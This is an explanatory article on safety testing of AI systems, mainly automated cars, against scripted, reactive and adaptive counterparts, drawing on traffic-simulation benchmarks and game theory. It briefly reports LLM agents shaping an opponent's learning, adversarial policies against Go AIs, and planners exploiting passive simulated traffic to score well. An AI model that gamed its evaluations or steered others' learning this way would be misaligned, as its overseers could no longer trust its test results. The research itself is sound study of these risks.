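# Safety tests against scripted counterparts, and how their results change when other agents adapt

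## What scripted, reactive and adaptive counterparts are

Many AI systems work among other agents. An automated car shares the road with drivers and pedestrians, a game program faces opponents, and a customer-service system talks to customers. Developers test such systems for safety before release, usually with a recording or a short program standing in for the other agents. This keeps the test cheap and repeatable, but it relies on the assumption that the other agents will keep behaving as they did in the test once they know what they are dealing with.

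Take an automated car on a main road with side streets. In the simulator, drivers waiting in the side streets pull out only when they have a gap of, say, six seconds. The car copes easily and passes. After release, people in the neighbourhood notice that this car brakes for anybody who pulls out in front of it, and some of them start to take gaps of three seconds. The software is the same as on the day of the test, and the emergency stops go up anyway. (The numbers are invented, and how often real drivers do this is still poorly known. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, call the mutual adjustment of drivers and automated cars the "critical missing ingredient" of traffic simulation, and add that datasets which follow it over time do not exist at scale.)

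A *counterpart* is any other agent that the system under test meets: a driver, pedestrian, player, user or AI agent. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. "Pull out when the gap is longer than six seconds" is a policy, and so is the neural network that steers the car. A *frozen system* is a system under test whose policy stays the same while others learn against it. The car in the example is frozen, as is any released model whose developer doesn't change its weights between updates.

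### Four kinds of counterpart

A *scripted* counterpart's behaviour is fixed before the test, and nothing the system under test does will change it. The simplest example is a recording. Developers log real traffic, replace one of the logged cars with their software and replay the rest. *Driving is a Game* (2025), a paper on motion planning, includes such a test. The surrounding cars keep to their recorded paths even when the car under test leaves the human driver's path. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind it will not slow down in response. A player who always throws rock, whatever the opponent does, is also scripted.

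A *reactive* counterpart responds to the system moment by moment, using a fixed rule or model. *Driving is a Game* also runs its planner among cars controlled by a learned model called SMART, and among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. According to Rahmani and colleagues, replay and simple rules remain the norm in widely used simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA.

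A counterpart labelled "reactive" may react very little. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned traffic simulators, describes a case in which an automated car joins a main road earlier than it did in the log, so the car behind has to yield. One simulator, TrajTok, slowed that car in time. Another, CATK, slowed it too little. A third, CTG, kept it close to its recorded path, much as a scripted counterpart would, and drove it into the automated car. These are single cases, so they don't show how often each simulator fails.

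An *adaptive* counterpart changes its way of behaving after it experiences the system or gets information about it. Even a perfect reactive model does not do this, and confusing the two is probably the easiest way to read too much into a test. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines the difference using a function τ, which takes everything an agent has observed so far and returns the policy it will now use. If the agent does not adapt, τ returns the same policy for every possible history. If it adapts slowly, each new policy is within some small distance ε of the last one. An agent that adapts abruptly has no such limit.

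Their survey's example of an unchanging strategy is tit-for-tat, from the repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect). Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Its moves depend on what the other player does, but its rule for choosing them never changes. Similarly, an IDM car slows when the automated car cuts in, but it uses the same formula however many times the two have met.

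Formally, a learner also follows a fixed rule, but one that looks further back, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that τ and the policy can be combined into a single map from histories to actions. For testing, the important difference is what a counterpart carries over from one encounter to the next. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) distinguishes *history*, which is what has happened within the current episode, from *context*, which is what earlier episodes revealed about how the other side learns. A reactive driver model uses history, the last few seconds of the current merge. An adaptive driver also uses context, perhaps from a month of merging in front of the same make of car. A tester can therefore check whether the simulator erases the counterpart's memory between runs. If it does, even a counterpart that is able to learn will be only reactive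 in that test.

(The theoretical literature uses the words differently. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) divides opponents into "oblivious" ones, which ignore the player as the weather does, and "adaptive" ones, which can react to the player's actions as other traders in a stock market do. A tit-for-tat player counts as adaptive there.)

Some adaptive counterparts also predict how the system will respond to a move, and choose the move to get that response. For example, a pedestrian who has read that a certain car always stops may step out in front of it the first time they encounter one. Garcia Segura and colleagues built a more elaborate version from two copies of a small language model, which played matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every episode. The other, the "shaper", updated only after five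 episodes, so its training reward depended on how its opponent had changed over that time. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, but the shaper steered its opponent into patterns of play that it could exploit.

A shaper can't influence the learning of a frozen system, so the concern is that the shaper will anticipate the system's behavior. But if the developer retrains the system on data from its deployment, counterparts can again influence what it learns.

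### Rock, paper, scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs that play rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 throws, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. One of the programs plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, whatever its opponent does.

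Suppose the system under test always throws rock. Against this scripted opponent it wins 60% of throws, draws 20% and loses 20%, a gain of 0.4 points a throw or about 400 a match. Always throwing scissors would break even, and always throwing paper would lose about 400. Rock is therefore the *best response*, the policy that does best against a given fixed policy, so further tuning against this opponent could not improve on it.

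If the opponent can learn, it settles on paper after a few throws, and rock loses every round from then on, about 1,000 points a match. A policy's *exploitability* is how much more a best response scores against it than against perfect play. Perfect play in this game means choosing at random with equal chances, and no opponent can average more than zero against it. So rock, the policy that looked best in the test, has the maximum exploitability of 1,000 points a match, while the random player's is zero. The problem extends beyond this example because the way to beat a predictable opponent is to exploit its habits, which makes a player predictable in turn.

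Reactive opponents also follow fixed patterns. One of the 43 programs always plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous throw. It beats the rock player from the second throw on, so it can appear to have learned. But a player who knows the rule can throw rock, scissors and paper in that order, repeatedly, and win every time after the first throw, because the program never changes its rule. Similarly, a driving system tuned for long enough against IDM traffic might come to depend on the formula's braking.

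A larger panel of opponents would partly fix this. The always-rock player lost about 610 points a match on average against the whole population, so a varied panel exposes it at once. Subtler weaknesses are harder to catch. For each program, Lanctot and colleagues compared the most that any other program in the panel could win from it with the most that a set of reinforcement-learning algorithms (programs that improve by trial and error) could win after training against it. The prewritten opponents' best results averaged 316 points, about three quarters of the learners' 420.

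Developers usually get learning opponents through *self-play*, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a policy cannot be exploited. Practical self-play may instead cycle through strategies, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock returns. The copies also learn alongside the agent only until training ends, and after release only the other side keeps learning.

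### The claim in symbols

Let H(π, σ) be the rate of harm when a system with policy π meets counterparts with policy σ. Harm could be collisions per million kilometres, or wrongly paid refunds per thousand conversations. The test uses some assumed counterparts σ₀ and measures H(π, σ₀). Deployment yields H(π, σ₁), where σ₁ is what the counterparts do once they have got used to the system, and so depends on π. The two are related by a line of bookkeeping:

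H(π, σ₁) = H(π, σ₀) + [H(π, σ₁) − H(π, σ₀)]

Running the same test for longer gives a more precise estimate of the first term, H(π, σ₀), but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the expression in brackets. This is true even if a developer simulates a billion kilometres and knows H(π, σ₀) to four decimal places.

The bracket can also reverse a comparison between systems. If each lost throw counts as a harm, the rock player is harmed in 20% of throws against the scissors-lover and the random player in 33%, so rock looks safer in the test. Against opponents who learn, the rock player's figure rises to nearly 100% and the random player's stays at 33%. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) formalises the right comparison. It models an opponent whose policy is a fixed function of the learner's last *m* policies, so the opponent's response settles once the learner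 has kept the same policy for *m* episodes. Each candidate policy is then evaluated against the response it would itself have produced. Real populations may not settle this way, because new drivers arrive and tricks spread online. In that case σ₁ changes over time, and H(π, σ₁) should be reported with the date it was measured.

The bracket can also be zero or negative. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent gains exactly what the system loses, but most counterparts on a road aren't trying to beat the system. A driver who pulls out early wants to save a few seconds, not to crash, and a nervous driver may leave an automated car more room than usual. Because exploitability describes a counterpart that is trying to win, the worst case and the likely case need separate estimates.

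### Shifts that the system causes

When real conditions differ from the test data, engineers call it distribution shift. The term usually refers to changes unrelated to the system, such as a snowy winter or a new speed limit. The shift from σ₀ to σ₁ happens because of the system. To tell the two kinds apart, one can ask whether the change would have happened if the developer had released a different system, or none. The three-second gaps, for example, would not have appeared in front of a car that did not brake for them.

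Machine-learning researchers call the same effect performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of loan customers who rearrange their finances to suit a bank's credit model until the model stops working. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They measure how strongly the data depend on the model with a constant ε, defined so that the distributions produced by two models differ by at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. When ε is zero, the model has no effect on its data, and any shift in the data has other causes.

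Ordinary shift and shift caused by the system look alike in monitoring data, because the numbers drift in both cases. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the framework, notes that practitioners commonly respond by retraining on newer data. This is sensible for ordinary shift, but when the system causes the shift, each retrained model produces a new distribution D(θ). Repeated retraining is then guaranteed to settle only under certain conditions, including a small enough ε.

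Economists made a similar argument half a century ago. The large forecasting models of the time contained behavioural constants estimated from past data, such as the share of income that households spend. Governments used these models to simulate new policies without changing the constants. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) objected that people decide what to spend and what to charge based on the policy they expect, so the constants depend on the policy. The best-known target of this objection, now called the Lucas critique, was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's model, suppliers produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. If a government keeps inflation permanently higher, suppliers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

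Lucas granted that the models were good at short-term forecasting but held that this was no evidence that their simulations of new policies were accurate. Similarly, a traffic simulator may reproduce today's roads very accurately and still supply the wrong σ for a car that has not yet driven on them. Lucas also warned against hoping that people would always respond slowly, since a tax surcharge announced as temporary would change spending habits at once. News of how a car behaves could change driving habits just as quickly. The critique does not estimate the size of the effect, and it assumes that people choose optimally. Where drivers or customers do not notice how the system behaves, or do not care, σ₁ may stay close to σ₀.

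It would be too pessimistic to conclude that no published claim can survive the reaction to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell a result that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954. Suppose that publishing a forecast *y* between 0 and 1 causes the outcome R(*y*), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge and has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true after everyone has read it. An accident rate that influences drivers can therefore still be stated correctly, provided that whoever states it has allowed for the influence. (The correct figure may of course be a bad one.)

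To allow for adaptation, an assessor first has to identify the assumed counterparts σ₀, which are the baseline for measuring any shift in results. The assessor can then roughly estimate the possible shift from what the counterparts stand to gain, and decide whether it is worth measuring. If it is, the best evidence is the measured response of real people and machines to the system. If too few have encountered it yet, the assessor can train opponents against the frozen system to see what a determined one achieves, and then let all sides learn to see where they end up. Repairs come next, and each one changes π and therefore σ₁, so the repaired system needs testing against counterparts that have had time to learn it. The assessor can state the claim, and the counterparts for which it holds, only after this testing.

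## Identify whom the system was tested against

A *planner* is the part of driving software that chooses the car's path and speed. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner called PlanTF on the same scenes and changed only the model that moved the surrounding cars. PlanTF's score rose from 60 to 73 out of 100. A test report may describe the assumed counterparts σ₀ in only a line of the set-up ("log replay", "IDM traffic", "reactive agents"), so a reader has to know what those terms mean.

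Both of PlanTF's scores come from nuPlan, a public benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). It contains 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each run starts from a recorded moment, and the planner then drives one car for 15 seconds. This is *closed-loop simulation*, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. The score is a weighted average of progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time left before a possible collision. A collision can cut the score to zero, but only if the tested car is at fault.

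### Recorded traffic

In log replay, the other road users behave as they did in real traffic, including double parking in Boston and following Pittsburgh's local customs about who turns left first. Replay is therefore a good test of whether a planner can handle a scene that really happened, as long as the tested car stays close to the human driver's path.

Once the tested car leaves the path the human driver took in the recording, replay can produce a false alarm when a recorded car fails to slow down for it. Replay can also hide a real risk when a recorded car gives way as its driver did for the human, because that driver might not have yielded to the way the software merges.

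*ReactSim-Bench* shows how badly replay can fail. In its 2,636 scenes, built from nuPlan data, the automated car does something feasible that the human driver did not do, such as turning another way, changing lanes or slowing down. With the other cars on replay, the automated car collided with at least one of them in 83% of scenes. The benchmark's developers picked scenes for conflict, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

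It also matters whom the recorded drivers were reacting to. Karnchanachari and colleagues used human drivers in their minivans and told them to drive naturally, because a planner that learns from partly automated driving might copy its faults. That choice is sensible for training, but it means the traffic around the vans was responding to human driving. A test that replays this traffic assumes people will treat an automated car the same way.

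### Traffic that follows a formula

nuPlan's second mode is meant to reduce false collisions. Vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds, follow the centre of their lane, and speed up or slow down according to the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how much faster it is going than the car ahead. The constants are the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the preferred time gap T and the standstill gap s₀. The second line gives the desired gap s\*, and the car brakes when the actual gap s is much smaller than s\*.

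For example, a car might be travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a desired speed of 20 m/s, while another car 40 metres ahead travels at 10 m/s. If a and b are both 2 m/s², T is 1.5 seconds and s₀ is 2 metres, the desired gap is 2 + 22.5 + 18.75 = 43.25 metres, slightly more than the actual gap. The acceleration is 2 × (1 − 0.32 − 1.17), or about −1 m/s², so the car slows gently.

Suppose an automated car moves over from the next lane, also at 10 m/s, and leaves a gap of 10 metres. The formula ignores it until it is in the lane. Then s drops to 10, and the result is −36 m/s², roughly four times what a real car can manage on a dry road. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes this behaviour in IDM cars, which ignore an attempt to change lanes and then brake too hard when it happens anyway. The paper adds that a planner can exploit such passive traffic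 to score well.

Tests in IDM traffic can show whether a planner follows, stops and keeps its distance sensibly among cars that do the same, but not much about how it negotiates a merge. Because the formula never changes, a tester who wants to simulate drivers who have learned to follow automated cars more closely has to lower T, the desired time gap, by hand.

In nuPlan, the formula controls only vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements even in the "reactive" mode because, as Karnchanachari and colleagues explain, their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". This leaves a large gap in the test. A pedestrian who steps out because the car always stops is uncooperative in this sense, but can appear only if one happened to be in the recording.

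Some learned planners do noticeably worse when the traffic changes from replay to IDM. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested several planners in both. PlanTF, which learned by imitating recorded drivers, fell from 84.6 to 76.1, and Diffusion Planner, another imitator, fell from 89.6 to 82.7. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates several candidate paths and picks the best, fell only from 92.8 to 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the imitators' losses to training in which the other cars never reacted.

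That is probably part of it, but the same experiment gives a reason for caution. When the tested car retraced the recorded human's path, its score fell further than any planner's, from 93.5 to 80.3. Some loss is to be expected, because a car retracing a path can't respond when the other cars leave their own recorded paths. But a drop that large suggests that IDM cars often get in the way of a car driving as a person did, which would also lower the scores of planners that imitate people.

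It also helps to check which part of the score changed. In IDM traffic, PlanTF's collision score improved slightly, from 94.2 to 95.2, while its progress score fell from 90.7 to 77.2. It got stuck or drove slowly more often, so the 8.5-point drop in its overall score isn't evidence that it became more dangerous.

Another advantage of PDM-Closed is that it extends the IDM. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a simpler IDM planner among IDM cars and warned that the shared assumptions might favour it unfairly. If the tested car and the traffic follow the same formula, the test shows little about how the car copes with drivers who follow a different one.

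### Traffic learned from recordings

Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM in nuPlan with a learned traffic model, a neural network trained on recorded driving to predict what each road user will do next. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible movements remain. The model updates ten times a second, so the cars can respond as the scene develops. To save computing time, it controls only the cars most likely to interact with the tested one, judged by distance, relative speed and heading. The other cars still replay their recorded movements.

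On the benchmark's hard set of scenes, the new traffic changed the ranking. PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while PlanTF rose from 60.34 to 73.41 and Diffusion Planner from 68.83 to 75.70. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic, and that their benchmark is fairer.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the second needs more support, and a similar experiment from the month before suggests the opposite. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with SMART, a learned model that predicts movements one after another, much as a language model predicts words. They ran 14 planners and baselines, and nearly all scores fell. The table shows how four tested cars scored on the hard set in the two experiments.

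| Tested car | IDM → diffusion traffic | IDM → SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 → 67.33 | 76 → 74 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 → 73.41 | 59 → 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 → 75.70 | 68 → 63 |
| Recorded human path | 68.80 → 85.85 | 69 → 64 |

The two groups' results agree to within a point and a half with IDM traffic, but with learned traffic they disagree even about which planner is better. PDM-Closed stays ahead of both imitators among SMART cars but falls behind both among diffusion cars. So knowing that a test used realistic learned traffic isn't enough to tell which planner is better, because the ranking depends on which learned model controlled the other cars.

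The results may differ partly because a diffusion traffic model favours a diffusion planner, since the two may have learned similar behaviour. This can't fully explain the difference, because PlanTF, which isn't a diffusion model, gained about twice as much as Diffusion Planner, and the recorded human path gained the most.

Another possibility is that the traffic in nuPlan-R stays close to the recordings. On a random set of scenes, its scores are close to those Jaeger and colleagues got from plain replay: 94.25 against 93.5 for the recorded human path, 84.98 against 84.6 for PlanTF, and 88.46 against 89.6 for Diffusion Planner. This is only a hint, because the two sets of scenes are different. If the traffic does stay close to the recordings, part of the imitators' gain comes from driving among traffic like that in their training data. It would help to run both traffic models on the same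 scenes and measure how far the cars stray from the recording in each.

The choice of scenes also affects the results. The hard set consists of the scenes in which PDM-Closed scored lowest, so they are hard for PDM-Closed in particular. On the random set, PDM-Closed still scored 90.62 in the diffusion traffic, higher than both imitators.

#### What "realistic" was measured against

Peng and colleagues checked their traffic for realism and found it clearly more realistic than the IDM's. For example, its spread of times-to-collision was much closer to that in the recordings. The check used eight-second runs with Diffusion Planner driving the tested car, but a planner's test run lasts 15 seconds. The check therefore doesn't show how the traffic behaves in the later seconds, or around a planner with a very different style.

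A more basic problem is that a model can match a recording closely and still react badly. *ReactSim-Bench* compared two older models, CTG and MTR. CTG's cars stayed closer to their recorded paths, with an average error of 1.9 metres against MTR's 2.5. But when the automated car did something new, CTG's cars caused 0.62 collisions with it per scene, compared with 0.15 for MTR's.

Realism tests can also overstate a model's realism by letting it control every car, including the automated one. The model can then coordinate the other cars' movements with the automated car's next move to avoid collisions. SMART caused about 0.01 collisions per scene under those conditions and 0.14 when the automated car's path came from outside, though these paths were also chosen to create conflicts, which accounts for some of the difference. Something similar could happen in planner tests. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou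 and colleagues, 2025) presents a single network that can serve as traffic simulator and as planner. Using it for both at once would repeat the problem of testing the IDM planner among IDM cars, because the two sides would tend to make compatible choices about who goes first.

A planner can also come to depend on the traffic it trained in. CaRL, which learned by trial and error among IDM cars, was the best planner overall in Hagedorn and colleagues' comparison and lost only about three points on the main sets when SMART took over. In lane changes through dense traffic, however, it dropped from 66 to 29. (There were only ten such scenes, so a single failure can move the average by up to ten points.)

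SMART and the diffusion model are both reactive but not adaptive. Their simulated drivers respond to the car during a run, but they don't learn from one run to the next how it behaves. The same is usually true of driving policies trained by self-play once their developers use them as traffic in a simulator. Hagedorn and colleagues also had SMART choose the most probable movement at every step, to make runs repeatable. Such a test would rarely include a driver who does something unlikely, such as forcing a merge because the automated car will yield, even if the recordings contained a few.

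Learned traffic still improves on the IDM where cars have to negotiate, and it is a better estimate of how people drive around a human-driven van, but it remains an estimate of σ₀. In their April 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues note that most simulation methods either treat every car as human-like or ignore how people adjust to automated ones. They suggest collecting data from controlled deployments that probe people's responses. They also discuss models of trust, in which a driver follows an automated car closely after seeing it drive smoothly and hangs back after seeing it stop abruptly. Such models could in principle give simulated drivers a memory. So far researchers have calibrated them in driving simulators but hardly connected them to traffic models, and they still lack the long-run road data that could correct them.

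### Test tracks and the regulator's model driver

On a test track, engineers typically move a dummy pedestrian or a soft replica of a car along a preset path. The platform may start moving when the tested car reaches a certain point, so the car can affect the timing but not the path. The test uses real sensors, brakes and tyres, so it is strong evidence about the car's hardware and reactions. nuPlan leaves these parts out, since its planners receive the positions of other road users directly. But a track test is no better than log replay as evidence about how other people behave, and is arguably worse, because an engineer wrote the script.

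Type-approval rules, which a vehicle must satisfy before it can go on sale, contain a model of a human driver. The model is a benchmark for the system being tested, though a reader could easily take it for a model of other road users. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, was the first regulation for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a trip, according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). It forbids the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. What counts as preventable is based on the simulated performance of a "skilled and attentive human driver" in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out to reveal an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) traces a similar standard, the competent and careful human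 driver, through Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers more highly automated vehicles.

In all three situations, the model driver drives the tested car, and the counterpart is the car that cuts in. Someone has to choose the counterpart's speed and distance as inputs, and *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* finds that the effect of this choice depends on the situation, the driver model and the pass criteria.

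Some arithmetic shows what this means when people adapt. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a paper on training simulated traffic to cause crashes, lists the parameters of one of the regulation's driver models. The driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², and the braking takes about half a second to build up. Suppose a car cuts in while going 10 m/s slower, and keeps to that speed. The model driver closes 7.5 metres before reacting and nearly 11 more while braking hard, so avoiding a crash takes a gap of about 18 metres. (This leaves out the model's safety margin and its gentler first stage of braking.)

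By this measure, a cut-in at 20 metres is preventable and one at 15 metres is not. If drivers learn that the automated car always brakes and begin to cut in at 15 metres, the resulting crashes count as unpreventable. An automated car with faster reactions would avoid some of them, but its collision rate could still rise without the car breaching the standard, which covers how well the car responds to a given cut-in, not how often or how closely people cut in.

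### Human participants

Of the usual options in driving tests, only human participants can adapt without being programmed to. They also do things that no model includes. But they may not have time to adapt during a test. Someone who meets the automated car once, in a half-hour session, shows a first reaction, which may be more cautious than how they would behave after a month of meeting it on the way to work. In a driving simulator, participants may also be less tempted than on a real road to push in front of a car that tends to yield, because arriving late has no consequences, and less afraid to do it, because a crash doesn't hurt.

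*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports experiments with automated lane changes in live traffic. It compares the distance at the start of each manoeuvre with the critical distance in UN rules, uses a model of an attentive driver to judge how hard the manoeuvre was on the car behind, and examines how sharply the safety driver in the following car braked. That driver is a real person facing real risk on a public road. But a safety driver normally knows that a test is under way and has no reason to take advantage of the automated car, so the braking data don't show how members of the public would respond.

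### Questions to ask of a test report

1. Which road users reacted to the tested car, and which followed a script? Ask separately about cars, cyclists and pedestrians, since "reactive traffic" may mean cars only.
2. What could the reactive ones respond to? An IDM car responds to the vehicle ahead in its own lane and to nothing beside it.
3. Where did their behaviour come from, and what kind of car were those people driving around at the time?
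4. Do the tested car and the traffic share a formula, a network or training data?
5. Does the result survive a second traffic model that works differently from the first?
6. Who chose the scenes, and by whose failures?
7. Which part of the score moved, and what happened to the collisions that the scoring rule did not blame on the tested car?
8. How many times did the same counterpart meet the system, did it remember the earlier meetings, and did it have anything to gain by using what it had learned?

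## Estimate how far the result could move

An assessor who knows the assumed counterparts σ₀ can start to estimate H(π, σ₁) − H(π, σ₀), the change in harm once people have got used to the system. A mathematical limit on this change holds for any system and any counterparts, but it is usually far too loose to be useful. To get a narrower range, the assessor has to ask what the counterparts stand to gain.

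### A limit that holds for any system

The *total variation distance* between two ways of behaving is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. If 1% of pedestrians used to step out and 30% do now, and everyone else waits, the distance is 0.29.

Suppose that in every situation the counterpart's new behaviour is within a distance δ of the old. One can then imagine the old and the new counterpart drawing on the same random numbers, arranged so that they pick the same action at least 1 − δ of the time. The system under test is frozen, so until the two counterparts disagree, the two episodes are identical. The chance that they agree through all T steps of an episode is at least (1 − δ)^T, so the chance that the episode unfolds differently is at most

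1 − (1 − δ)^T

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a method for training agents, proves this inequality for an agent whose own policy changes a little with each update. The same argument holds when the counterpart's policy changes instead. Whether an episode ends in harm can change only if the episode unfolds differently, so the share of episodes that end in harm can't change by more than this amount.

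A 15-second run at ten steps a second has 150 steps. If δ is 0.001, the limit is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%. If every changed run ended in a crash, the car would crash about once every two minutes, far more often than any developer would claim for a car on public roads. To guarantee at most one extra crash in a million runs, δ would have to be below about 7 in a billion, and nobody could realistically observe pedestrians enough to establish that for every situation.

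A small δ in every situation is also a poor description of how people adapt. A pedestrian who has learned that a car always yields walks along the pavement as before but behaves very differently at the kerb. δ has to cover the situation where behaviour changes most, so it may be 0.29 or even 1, and the formula then allows almost any change in the result.

So a test against a script guarantees almost nothing by itself about what happens after people adapt. The result may still not move very far, because the limit is the worst case, in which every changed episode is a crash. In most of those episodes, the car would presumably brake and the pedestrian would get across.

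### Assuming that people respond only so strongly

Engineers can get a tighter limit by assuming something about how the other agents respond. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car among pedestrians. It starts from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. An engineer records pedestrians' paths, measures how far each one strayed from its predicted path, and picks a radius that covers, say, 95% of those deviations. The planner then keeps the car at least that far from the predicted paths. The guarantee holds only if future pedestrians behave like the recorded ones, so it fails when a new driving policy changes what they do.

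To restore it, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that paths shift by at most β metres for each unit of change in the car's controls, and they widen the radius by the largest shift this allows. As an invented example, suppose 95% of pedestrians stayed within 1.2 metres of the prediction, β is 0.5 metres per m/s², and the new policy's acceleration never differs from the old one's by more than 1 m/s². The new radius is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 metres. The engineer then deploys the new policy, measures again and repeats the calculation.

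The guarantee's weak point is that someone has to know β. In the paper's equations, a pedestrian's next position depends on where the pedestrian and the car are, what the car is doing, and chance. These pedestrians are therefore only reactive, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person who has spent a month learning that the car always stops. Such a person may also change behavior abruptly, waiting while they have any doubt about the car and walking once they have none. A small change in the car's policy could then produce a large change in the path.

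Related methods have similar gaps. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also gives the other agents reactive policies, and looks for a safety margin at which their behaviour stops shifting. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some methods guarantee only that the process eventually settles, or that errors stay within the limit on average over a long run. Neither guarantee offers much protection to a pedestrian who meets the car just after an update.

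### The crossing game

A more precise estimate for pedestrians requires knowing why they wait now. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, treats an encounter at a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, whoever goes first saves time and whoever yields loses a little. If neither yields, the pedestrian may be injured or killed, while the driver has much less to lose.

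Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, even where the law gives pedestrians priority, because the driver might be distracted, drunk or, in an example from UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, a sociopath. Saving a few seconds isn't worth that risk. If pedestrians know that a car will notice them and always yield, the risk disappears and crossing becomes the better choice. Millard-Ball's own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake.

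The pedestrian's choice fits in one line. Let *b* be the value of crossing now, *c* the cost of being hit and *q* the chance that the car doesn't stop. Stepping out pays when (1 − q)b is greater than qc, which is the same as

q < b / (b + c)

A safer car has a lower *q*, which protects people who step out by mistake but also makes stepping out on purpose more attractive.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assign payoffs to a similar game between a cyclist and a car. The cyclist gets 20 points for riding across in front of a car that stops, −500 for being hit, and between 3 and 8 for waiting, depending on the kind of car and what it does. The payoffs are arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but they show how the players' incentives affect the collision rate. When the driver is human, in equilibrium the cyclist rides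 out about 6% of the time and the driver fails to stop about 2.7% of the time, so there is one collision in roughly 590 encounters. When the car is automated, it always stops and the cyclist always rides out. Simulated collisions therefore fall as the share of automated cars rises.

That result depends on the automated car always stopping. If it sometimes fails to stop, it would have to fail less than once in 590 encounters to do as well as the human driver, because the cyclist now rides out every time. But with these payoffs, riding out remains the cyclist's better choice until the car fails about 3% of the time. Between those two failure rates, more cyclists get hit than with the human driver, even though each is making the better choice for themselves.

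#### What the game assumes

How far the result moves also depends on whether people can tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Volvo planned not to mark the automated cars in its pilot programme, and that pedestrians who are unsure may wait to check that a car has seen them. Suppose human drivers fail to stop for a cyclist 30% of the time and automated cars always stop. Using the payoffs above, a cyclist who can't tell them apart should ride out only when about 90% of the cars are automated, while one who can tell would ride out in front of every automated car from the first day. The high share needed when cars are unmarked may be why Millard-Ball said in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) that asserting one's right of way becomes worthwhile once there are enough self-driving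 cars on the street. He also expected some people to keep letting the cars through.

The first version of the game also leaves out the police. In a second version, Michieli and Badia add a fine of 15 points for crossing in front of a car that stops, and in the new equilibrium the cyclist waits and the car goes. The fine alone would not produce this result, because it cuts the reward for riding across from 20 to 5, which is still more than the 3 points the first version gave for waiting while an automated car also waits. Waiting becomes the better choice because the second version also raises those 3 points to 15. Michieli and Badia assume that every offender pays the fine. If the police caught one in ten, the expected fine would be 1.5 points.

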